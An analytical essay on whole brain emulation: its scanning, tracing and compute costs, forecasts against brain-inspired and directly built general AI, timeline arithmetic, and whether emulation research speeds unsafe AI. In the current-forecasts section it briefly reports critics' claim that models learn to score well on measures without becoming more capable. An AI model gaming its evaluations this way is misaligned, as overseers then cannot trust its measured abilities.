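| Tracing | Map a whole fly, but only small parts of a mouse | About $1,000 per rodent neuron for proofreading alone | People correcting the software's mistakes |
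| Learning the neuron rules | Record up to a million mouse neurons at once, about twice a second | Over $10 million for one fish larva, recorded and then scanned | No method reaches every neuron in a mammal's brain |
| Running the model | Simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, far below real time | About 20 graphics processors for a mouse, 20,000 for a human | Memory, and moving data between processors |

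### The falling cost of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that making a complete wiring map of a mouse brain would require running twenty electron microscopes continuously for about five years. Having people proofread the software's tracing would then cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks the same map could be made in five years for about $100 million.

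Nearly all of that saving has to come from proofreading. Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to fix these mistakes in a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more in a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches. At 40 hours for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, the work would take 1.4 million people working full time for a year. By January 2025, people had proofread the axons of fewer than 2 percent of the neurons in the MICrONS map of mouse cortex.

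Schons credits three advances. The first is in expansion microscopy, the swelling method in Davidad's plan. It can now enlarge tissue about twentyfold, enough to trace neurons without an electron microscope. The second comes from E11 Bio, a non-profit that makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins. Stains turn each combination into a different colour, so software can match two fragments of a cell even across a gap. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than using a single colour. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program trained on the shapes of thousands of checked neurons. It rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape, and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

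Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 80 gives roughly $90 million to $260 million. Adding its imaging costs brings the total to about $290 million to $560 million, so mapping a brain for $100 million would also require cheaper imaging or even better software. Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, because the first project has to buy the microscopes. The higher figure is easier to believe, because E11 Bio's piece of hippocampus was only about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and problems that are rare in a small sample could become expensive in a whole brain.

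Current projects also cover much less than a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a $150 million programme called BRAIN CONNECTS. In one of its projects, researchers at the Allen Institute, a non-profit in Seattle, plan to spend five years imaging up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain, with two electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Another project, led by Harvard, appears to have lost its NIH support in 2025, though its technical work seems to be continuing. The programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. To meet its target of emulating a mouse by 2028, Eon Systems will have to work without a complete map.

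### From mouse to human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Scanning costs depend mostly on volume and can be worked out from the speed of existing microscopes.

LICONN, an expansion method that shows enough detail to trace neurons, imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects data 56 times faster, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's detail, each microscope would image about 75 cubic millimetres a year.

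| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 500 mm³ | about 1.2 million mm³ |
| Years of scanning for one LICONN microscope | 370 | 890,000 |
| Years of scanning for one combined microscope | 7 | 16,000 |
| Raw images at 10-nanometre resolution | 0.5 exabytes | 1,000–1,400 exabytes |
| Memory needed to run the model | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |

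An ExA-SPIM microscope costs up to $250,000. If the combined version cost the same, a team could buy 3,200 of them for $800 million and scan a human brain in five years. Davidad's plan assumed much slower scanning and needed 600,000 microscopes for ten years. The cost therefore depends heavily on a machine that nobody has built. The $800 million also excludes staff, chemicals and storage. If identifying the receptors took several rounds of staining, the team would have to image the tissue again after each round.

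Tracing costs depend more on the number of neurons. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. A $100 million mouse map would bring that down to $1.43. At the same price per neuron, a human map would cost $123 billion. Schons gets a similar figure, about $100 billion, by multiplying the mouse cost by 1,000. But he also expects the first human emulation, including the wiring map, to cost only tens of billions, which would require the price per neuron to keep falling between the mouse project and the human one. The price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost $1 billion.

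### Neuron rules and computers

The most direct way to fit a model of a brain would be to record every neuron in that brain. Sampling each neuron 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a person. The largest recordings of mouse cortex produce about two million a second. Zanichelli and colleagues find that recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, recording a whole human brain would become possible in about a century. Capacity has grown faster since 2008, increasing about a hundredfold in total, but even at that rate it would take about 60 years.

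It probably can't continue in mammals. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a living mouse's brain. The optical methods also require genetic changes to the neurons, which researchers can't ethically make in people. Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells in a human brain.

Emulators therefore hope to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They would learn to do this in flies and fish, where they can both record neurons' activity and map their structure, and then apply it to mice and people. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus has recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same brain. Schons calls the general approach speculative, and says that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could determine how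 much data it needs.

A method that works in a fish could fail in a mouse, and without complete recordings nobody could check it neuron by neuron. The update rules would need separate experiments on cultured neurons, which could add billions of dollars to the cost. Learning the neuron rules is the least predictable of the four jobs, which is the main reason to take the late end of Schons's range seriously.

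Computers are less of a problem. A human model made of the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors, and AI companies already have larger clusters. It would need that many mainly for their memory. Storing the model's 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes would take 12,500 to 37,500 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model that learns would need more memory, because it would also have to store a record of each synapse's recent activity.

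The processors also have to exchange signals quickly. The human-scale simulation mentioned earlier, which researchers at Fudan University ran in 2024, was slow mainly because its processors had to wait for messages from one another. It had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member.

### The forecasts

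Schons expects accurate emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that works, a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and then a human one. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and arrive ten years later.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". This adds little independent support, because the institute was reporting on the same study, which its researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote.

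Byrnes was much less optimistic. Counting from 2021, his guess of 100 years puts emulation at about 2121. He wouldn't rule out brain-inspired general AI in 20 or 30 years, which would be between 2041 and 2051. The early end of Schons's forecast for emulation falls between those dates. If Schons's early date and Byrnes's guess about AI were both right, the two technologies would arrive almost together, and premise 4 would be much less secure.

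But Schons is forecasting something easier than whole brain emulation as the roadmap defines it. He expects the first human model to combine data from many people, so it would be a generic human brain without anyone's memories or personality. Copying a particular person would come later, and he gives no date for it.

All these dates depend on funding. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, though the total depends heavily on what counts as basic. A $30 billion human project would cost as much as 60 years of that funding. They think a working mouse emulation would probably attract large investments in a human one, so a delay in the mouse emulation could delay the funding for a human emulation as well as the research.

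### Brain projects announced in 2026

Stanford University announced the most ambitious new project in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Private donors are paying, and Stanford won't say how much.

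The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes how the project combines two ways of recording brain activity from outside the skull. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head time it to within about a millisecond. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, and describe what they remember. Stanford's *Milestone* reports that the team has already tested a network with 80 billion parameters in a 24-hour run on 192 GPUs. The team plans a full training run of 30 days.

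The resulting model would be a simulation, because it would learn to predict activity without a scan of anyone's wiring. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and an MRI scanner measures only their combined effect. The Stanford team hopes that a model trained to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will recover finer detail than either recording shows. That would help emulators a great deal, since they also have to infer what neurons do. However, many different patterns of firing could produce the same combined effect, so the team would have to check the details against recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Until someone does, the project resembles Gwern's idea of training AI on brain data more than it resembles emulation.

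Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that measurement, more than computing power, limits how closely anyone can copy a living person's brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes their proposal to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics about the rest and MRI scans of the individual. This would avoid waiting for a complete connectome, but most of the person's synapses, and probably most of their memories, would be guesses.

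A centre at IIT Madras in India is mapping 100 human brains, from a foetus's to an 85-year-old's. It cuts each adult brain into 8,000 to 10,000 sections, according to NDTV's *In A First, IIT Madras To Maps 100 Human Brains*. The sections are 10 to 20 micrometres thick, hundreds of times thicker than the slices used for a connectome, and they show cells but not the wiring between them. The centre is learning how to process whole human brains on an industrial scale, which a future scanning project would also have to do.

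### If general AI comes first

General AI might arrive before any of these dates and then help build an emulation by doing the proofreading, writing the software and choosing better experiments. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across the whole project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue at speeds limited by chemistry and physics.

A memo posted on LessWrong in 2026 estimated how long emulating a human brain would take even with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimate was about six months if every step worked the first time and about $10 billion of equipment was available, but more realistically over a year.

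Several of the delays are biological. The cultured neurons used to measure update rules take one to three months to mature. An AI could choose the most informative experiments, but it couldn't make the cells mature much faster. It might avoid some of the wait by simulating the molecules in a synapse instead. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment, although better algorithms could reduce the difference.

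The team would then have to test its methods on mice, because it couldn't rescan a person's brain if the first scan missed an important protein. The memo allows two months for each round of scanning a mouse, building the model and fixing what went wrong. Some tests could take longer. For example, someone would have to watch a real mouse for several weeks to find out whether an emulated one forms memories as it does over that time.

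The human scan comes last. Workers or robots would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre, and soak every block in chemicals that have to spread through it, set and swell. This treatment takes four or five days for one block and at least several weeks for a whole brain. Imaging would take a year with 16,000 of the combined microscopes, or three months with 64,000. Factories now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so production would have to expand first.

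A superintelligent AI could skip most of this if it invented a way to scan a living brain in enough detail, but no known signal could carry that much information out without damaging the brain. The scan would have to capture details about 15 nanometres across throughout more than a litre of tissue. MRI is thousands of times too coarse, and light microscopes can't see deep enough. Still, nobody has proved that a better method is impossible.

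The estimate of a year also assumes AI that is much more capable than human experts. An AI that only matched them would still speed up the tracing and the software, but it might need many years to discover the rules neurons follow. People would also have to be willing to pay for an emulation when machines could already do the same intellectual work. An emulation could therefore follow general AI by a year or two, or by decades. If superintelligent AI arrived in the early 2030s and somebody paid for the project, a human emulation could be ready well before Schons's date of the late 2040s.

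## What does the order imply for AI timelines?

The first human brain emulation is probably decades away, unless general AI arrives first and speeds up the work. If the four premises are true, brain-inspired AI will come before emulation. Neither claim implies a date for general AI, because the direct route could produce it before either technology arrives.

### Three dates

Let D be the year in which the direct route would produce general AI if nobody got there another way. Let N be the year in which researchers understand enough of the brain to design a general AI from it, and C the number of years it takes to build and train one. E is the year of the first human emulation. General AI arrives in year T, the earliest of the three dates:

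T = min(D, N + C, E)

Any of the dates can be "never". If brain-inspired AI always comes before emulation, N + C is always smaller than E. Then E can't be the earliest date, and the formula becomes

T = min(D, N + C)

Someone who accepts the order can therefore forecast general AI without forecasting emulation at all. A few invented dates show what this means.

| Direct route (D) | Insight plus building (N + C) | Emulation (E) | General AI (T) |
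|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2033 + 3 = 2036 | 2070 | 2036 |
| 2040 | 2033 + 3 = 2036 | 2150 | 2036 |
| 2030 | 2033 + 3 = 2036 | 2150 | 2030 |

Delaying emulation by 80 years makes no difference to T, but early emulation would imply early general AI. If somebody emulates a human brain in 2034, general AI will exist by then at the latest, because the emulation can do a person's intellectual work. Either brain-inspired AI will have arrived even earlier, or the order was wrong.

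The emulation date is thus an upper limit on the date of general AI, so the chance of general AI by a given year can't be lower than the chance of emulation by that year. A forecaster who gives emulation a 10 percent chance by 2045 can't consistently give general AI only 5 percent.

A delay to emulation can still be indirect evidence about AI, depending on the cause. If microscopes turn out to be more expensive than expected, only E moves back. If the cortex turns out to be harder to understand than expected, N moves back too, but D stays the same.

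The upper limit also depends on what counts as general AI. A frozen emulation might not qualify, because it couldn't learn a job. An emulation could also be too expensive to qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is based on a survey in which general AI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A human emulation would need about 20,000 graphics processors. If they rented for $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run, while the limit for work done by a $100-an-hour professional would be $500 an hour. By that definition, general AI could arrive years after the first emulation.

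### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives the direct route a 60 percent chance of producing general AI by 2035, brain insight a 15 percent chance, and emulation a 1 percent chance. The 15 percent covers the whole route, including building the AI.

| Assumption | Calculation | General AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| The three routes are independent | 1 − 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.99 | 66.3% |
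| Emulation happens only after brain-inspired AI | 1 − 0.40 × 0.85 | 66.0% |
| The insight route fails, and emulation with it | 1 − 0.40 | 60.0% |

Whether the order holds changes the total by about a third of a percentage point. The insight route adds six points, and the direct route accounts for most of the total.

The six points depend on an assumption that is probably false, that success on one route tells us nothing about success on the other. A forecaster can avoid it by asking how likely the insight route is to succeed by 2035 *if the direct route has not*. With that probability as q, and leaving out emulation, the chance of general AI is

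0.60 + 0.40 × q

| When the insight route succeeds | q | General AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the direct route does too | 0 | 60% |
| Mostly if the direct route does too | 0.05 | 62% |
| Independently of the direct route | 0.15 | 66% |
| Mostly if the direct route fails | 0.30 | 72% |
| Only if the direct route fails | 0.375 | 75% |

The insight route has a 15 percent chance overall in every row, but its effect on the forecast ranges from zero to 15 percentage points.

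There are reasons to expect q to be low. Both routes benefit from cheaper chips, and a law against building general AI could block both. Good AI could also help neuroscientists make the discovery, in which case brain insight would come soonest in the futures where it was least needed. On the other hand, if large language models stopped improving, investors would have more reason to fund alternatives, and many machine-learning researchers would be looking for a new idea. The models might stall because they lack something the brain has, which would make studying the brain more useful. Nobody has good data on which of these effects are stronger.

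### Mistakes that are easy to make

An emulation date can be a poor forecast of general AI, though people sometimes treat it as one. In 2021, Byrnes guessed that emulation would arrive around 2121. But in *Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years. That is between 2031 and 2051, about 70 to 90 years before his emulation date.

Another mistake is to count one advance in neuroscience twice. Suppose somebody discovers how the cortex learns, and the forecaster in the example raises the insight route from 15 to 20 percent and emulation from 1 to 3 percent. Adding the two increases would make general AI seven points more likely. But if emulation happens only after brain-inspired AI, the extra emulations all occur in futures that already have general AI. Some of the extra successes by the insight route also occur in futures where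 the direct route succeeds, so the chance of general AI rises only from 66 to 68 percent.

A forecaster can also count the same discovery in the forecast for the direct route. They might give that route 60 percent partly because engineers will borrow ideas from neuroscience, and then add 15 percent for brain insight. The borrowed ideas belong to the insight route if they are new findings about the brain, and to the direct route if engineers already use them. Either choice is reasonable as long as the forecaster counts each idea only once.

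The order also doesn't determine when general AI or emulation will arrive. General AI would come first whether the two arrived in 2030 and 2050 or in 2090 and 2300, so the order doesn't show that general AI is close. General AI also isn't necessarily far off just because nobody understands the cortex. The claim is that understanding comes before emulation, and general AI built directly doesn't have to wait for that understanding.

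### How far should a new connectome move a forecast?

A forecaster should change their estimates very little when a brain map they already expected arrives. If they thought there was a 90 percent chance of a new connectome this year, its arrival can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In the worked example, that would raise the chance of the insight route from 15 percent to at most 16.7 percent, and the overall chance of general AI from 66.0 percent to at most 66.7 percent. The real change would normally be smaller.

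A surprising map could change the forecast more. Suppose a complete mouse connectome appeared years ahead of schedule, and this was twice as likely if brain insight produces general AI by 2035 as if it doesn't. The odds of the insight route succeeding by then would double from 15:85 to 30:85, raising its probability from 15 to 26 percent. The overall chance of general AI by 2035 would rise to about 70 percent.

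A factor as high as two is hard to justify, since AI developers don't yet use any algorithm derived from the worm, fly or mouse maps. A connectome should change a forecast of emulation more, because an emulation requires one.

By contrast, if a program learned from experience as the cortex does, N would be in the past and only the building time C would remain. If that raised the insight route's chance to 80 percent, the overall chance would be 92 percent. A forecaster who follows neuroscience for clues about AI should therefore pay more attention to working learning algorithms than to the size of brain maps.

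### The direct route in December 2026

The direct route has advanced a great deal, most visibly in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as some of the most important in mathematics.

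AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because Anthropic uses AI in its research.

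Some researchers doubt the METR result. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports two criticisms: that Anthropic removed so much data from the public version that outsiders can't check it properly, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. If the second criticism is right, some of the acceleration comes from increased spending and may not continue when money runs short.

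Current models' abilities are also uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace Patel's video editor, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The difference seems to be that a computer can check a proof but not a film edit, so a model can get reliable feedback when it practises proofs. So the direct route has produced superhuman results in some intellectual work, but not yet general AI.

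None of this required an emulation or a theory of the cortex. According to Patel, even the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, combined ideas that machine-learning researchers already had, and someone could have invented it two years earlier. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. This suggests that engineers can improve models a lot without a new learning algorithm, though it can't show how much a very different algorithm would add.

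### Current forecasts

Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. The new forecast is based on the idea that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. Researchers can score a new training method by how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen, or by how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI agents could therefore try a huge number of methods and keep the ones that work. Critics answer that choosing good measures is most of the difficulty, because models learn to score well without becoming more generally capable.

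Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less sure that this process will reinforce itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks it can, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback could sustain itself only if it were 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest.

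The lowest near-term probabilities come from a larger group, the experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026. The institute asked them about AI that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job.

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
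|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same event as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
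| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same as the superforecasters | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |

The AI Futures Project's figures come from *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a November review of recent forecasts. They are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They aren't independent of Kokotajlo's, since he is a member of the group.

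The survey's median of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it arrives this century gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. On these figures, the overall chance doesn't pass 50 percent until the late 2050s.

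The survey asked when most of the panel would *agree* that general AI exists, which could be some time after it does. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR found that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours, so the same experts might give earlier dates for general AI today.

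Even so, forecasters disagree widely about when general AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project thinks something close to it may arrive within about a year, while the median expert in the survey thinks it will probably take decades. Emulation contributed only a third of a point in the worked example, so settling every disagreement about brain scanning would barely narrow this gap.

### If language models stall

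Unlike most of these forecasters, Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much data, training or extra software developers add. He doesn't consider them general AI either, because none can found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can. Byrnes expects that algorithm to be fairly simple, like the learning algorithm he believes the cortex runs, and thinks developers are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

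Byrnes sets D at "never", so T equals N + C. He expects C to be short. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a brain-like AI to human level from scratch, and that once such an AI did anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to make it superintelligent. In *Two subsystems* he allows a couple of years for writing, debugging and training the system. He also expects the few innate drives it needs to be fairly easy to program, though he admits that this is very hard to predict.

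*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also argues that needing a new kind of AI wouldn't mean a long wait. Language models took years to develop largely because companies had to build up their computing power, and that power now exists. If somebody invented a better method in 2030, a leading company could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain. This is a good argument that C would be short, but it doesn't help us estimate N, which could still be 2030 or 2080.

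Since N is the uncertain part, Byrnes's forecast is mostly a guess about when somebody will have the right idea. He gave "probably 5–25 years" in 2025 and repeated the range in January 2026, adding that it could be more or less. He seems not to have changed his mind about language models since. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, May 2026) included a segment on Byrnes called "LLMs Aren't the Final Paradigm".

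One objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm if it existed. Byrnes agrees that large, profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, but says that some do, such as wheels on suitcases. He also compares the algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found as of 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. The comparison makes it believable that the algorithm exists, but gives no reason to expect anyone to find it within 25 years.

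The 2026 results are evidence against Byrnes's view, though they don't refute it. Models that solve famous problems in mathematics can do more than repeat what people have written, and a stall looks less likely than it did a year ago. But Byrnes's test was a long project in the real world with no human help, and Patel's remark about the video editor suggests that models still fail at much easier jobs of that kind. Byrnes expected the question to be settled "quite soon".

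How much the insight route matters therefore depends almost entirely on whether and when someone expects the direct route to work. Suppose brain insight has a 20 percent chance of having worked by some date if the direct route hasn't. It would then add 2 percentage points to the forecast of someone who gives the direct route a 90 percent chance by that date, 10 points for someone who gives it 50 percent, and the full 20 for Byrnes. On Patel's and Kokotajlo's timelines, brain insight has little time to matter. It has about 14 years on Erdil's median, and several decades on the timelines of many of the surveyed experts.

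Restrictions on AI could also make q higher than it looks today. If governments limited only the training of very large models, they would delay the direct route but barely affect a researcher with one graphics card. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train a brain-like AI once the method is known, and doubts that regulators could stop them.

The two routes might also merge. Kokotajlo expects automated AI research to quickly remove AI's current weaknesses, including its need for far more data than a person needs. If AI agents did this by trying out learning algorithms, they might arrive at something like the cortex's method without using neuroscience, and the direct route would come first after all. If they found the method by analysing brain recordings, it would count as brain insight, but progress in language models would have determined when it arrived.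 Byrnes doubts that language models will be more than a useful tool in the search, as ordinary software already is. He adds that who finds the algorithm matters little to him, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

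## Would faster brain research bring AI sooner?

Some people want a human brain emulation to exist before general AI, because an emulated person would start out with human values. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emulation research, also thinks this research could teach people enough about human nature to help them align AI, meaning give it goals that people would endorse. But if researchers come to understand parts of the brain along the way, funding emulation could instead speed up brain-inspired AI and bring general AI sooner.

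### The 2011 workshop

Emulation was popular at first. In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought it would be a safer route to general AI, according to *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* by Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI).

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, Salamon explained that emulation is attractive partly because it could give the leading country more time to work out how to build AI safely. If that country were four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than a living brain, they would have 4,000 years of their own time.

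That speed now looks far too high. The 2026 LessWrong memo, which estimated how quickly a superintelligent AI could emulate a brain, puts the limit at roughly five times human speed on current hardware. The processors must update the neurons 10,000 times per simulated second, and all of them must finish one update before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update. At ten times, they would have only 10, but the calculation alone takes about 11. A four-year lead would therefore give the emulated researchers about 20 years.

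Salamon also saw a problem with trying to make emulation come first. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them would also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon didn't know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, discussed whether humanity should speed up emulation technology. They gave an 85 percent probability that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation. One of their reasons was that Microsoft Windows code is already hard to reverse engineer, and the brain is probably much harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* objects that emulation is not reverse engineering, since programs such as VirtualBox can run Windows without anyone having worked out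 all its code. But as Byrnes said of ordinary software, nobody knows neurons as well as engineers know processors. So the Windows comparison will persuade only people who already think emulation requires understanding.

The participants also estimated the chance of a good outcome for humanity, depending on which technology came first. They gave roughly 14 percent if AI built from scratch came first, whether or not its makers had designed it to be safe. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they gave the same estimate if either emulation or brain-inspired AI came first.

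That second figure combines two very different futures, so it depends on the order. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a good outcome is 37 percent if emulation comes first and 10 percent if brain-inspired AI does. With an 85 percent chance that brain-inspired AI comes first, the average is

0.15 × 0.37 + 0.85 × 0.10 ≈ 0.14

If each were equally likely to come first, the average would be about 24 percent, and speeding up emulation would look much better than leaving AI to be built from scratch.

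Since the two estimates were equal, the participants used timelines to break the tie. Faster work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and they thought an earlier date made a good outcome less likely. They concluded by a very narrow margin that humanity should not speed up emulation, though they acknowledged in their report that the exercise had many shortcomings. A reader asked whether the same argument applied to AI built from scratch, and the institute answered that it did.

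The kind of AI that arrives sooner could matter too. The participants ranked brain-inspired AI as easier to control than AI built from scratch without special attention to safety. Bostrom holds nearly the opposite view. Eth reports the argument that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of the three kinds because its design would be messier.

The workshop assumed that emulation research could make a real difference to AI, but many AI researchers would have disagreed. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46 percent of people from conferences on general AI included emulation, while none of the respondents among the 100 most-cited authors in AI did.

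### The case that emulation research is harmful

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a stronger version of the workshop's argument. It argues that although a complete human emulation would be very good for humanity, solving 5 to 95 percent of the problems on the way would be quite bad, because AI developers would use whatever they could. It also argues that a project that makes any progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

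The essay compares this with AI safety research. Safety researchers who avoided the ideas behind advanced AI didn't find out how to make it safe. Those who worked on such ideas in public didn't either, but they did help make AI more capable.

Researchers trying to emulate a brain could add to the danger by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. If they don't know how certain neurons learn, they can train an artificial substitute until the whole model performs well, much as Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of the fly's visual system to detect motion. A substitute that performs well is easier to find than one that also works the way a human brain does. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become less human as it learned. The researchers would also have shown AI developers how to turn parts of a brain into something more powerful.

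Suppose a project has a chance p of finishing, which would bring a benefit B, and does harm H if it doesn't finish. It is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

If the benefit is ten times the harm, p has to be above 9 percent. The essay makes a good case that p is small, but it doesn't estimate H.

So far H seems to have been small, since AI developers have not used any algorithm from the worm, fly and mouse models. The essay answers that brain research hasn't yet got far enough to offer them much. This is a fair reply, but it also makes a modest grant look less dangerous. If a human emulation costs $30 billion, a $100 million grant would pay for a third of 1 percent of it. Modest grants are most worrying if the cortex's learning algorithm is among the cheaper things to discover.

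### Speeding up only the safer parts

A funder could try to avoid the problem by choosing research that helps emulation much more than it helps AI. In April 2023, Byrnes argued that mapping connectomes is research of this kind.

Byrnes would like researchers to understand the cortex as late as possible, to leave more time for AI safety work. He would like them to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, because he thinks human social instincts such as compassion come from there. Otherwise, people might have learning algorithms powerful enough for general AI without knowing how to give them such instincts. He thinks researchers are working in the wrong order, because nearly all of those who are best at algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

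Better maps would help correct this if Byrnes is right that the cortex learns and the hypothalamus and brainstem steer. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned, like the weights of a trained network, and only indirectly how the animal learned it. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the wiring is a large part of what researchers want to know. They have mapped little of it in detail except the circuits that matter for common diseases, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. Byrnes most wants maps of human brains, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

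This plan looks less safe if Marblestone is right that AI lacks the brain's specialised loss functions, because some of those probably depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Research on these regions, which Byrnes most wants to speed up, could then be especially useful to AI developers, though he expects them to need only a few innate drives.

The maps may also come too late to speed up AI. In 2023 Byrnes thought it reasonable to hope for complete maps of primate brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s, but the main US programme is still preparing to map a mouse brain.

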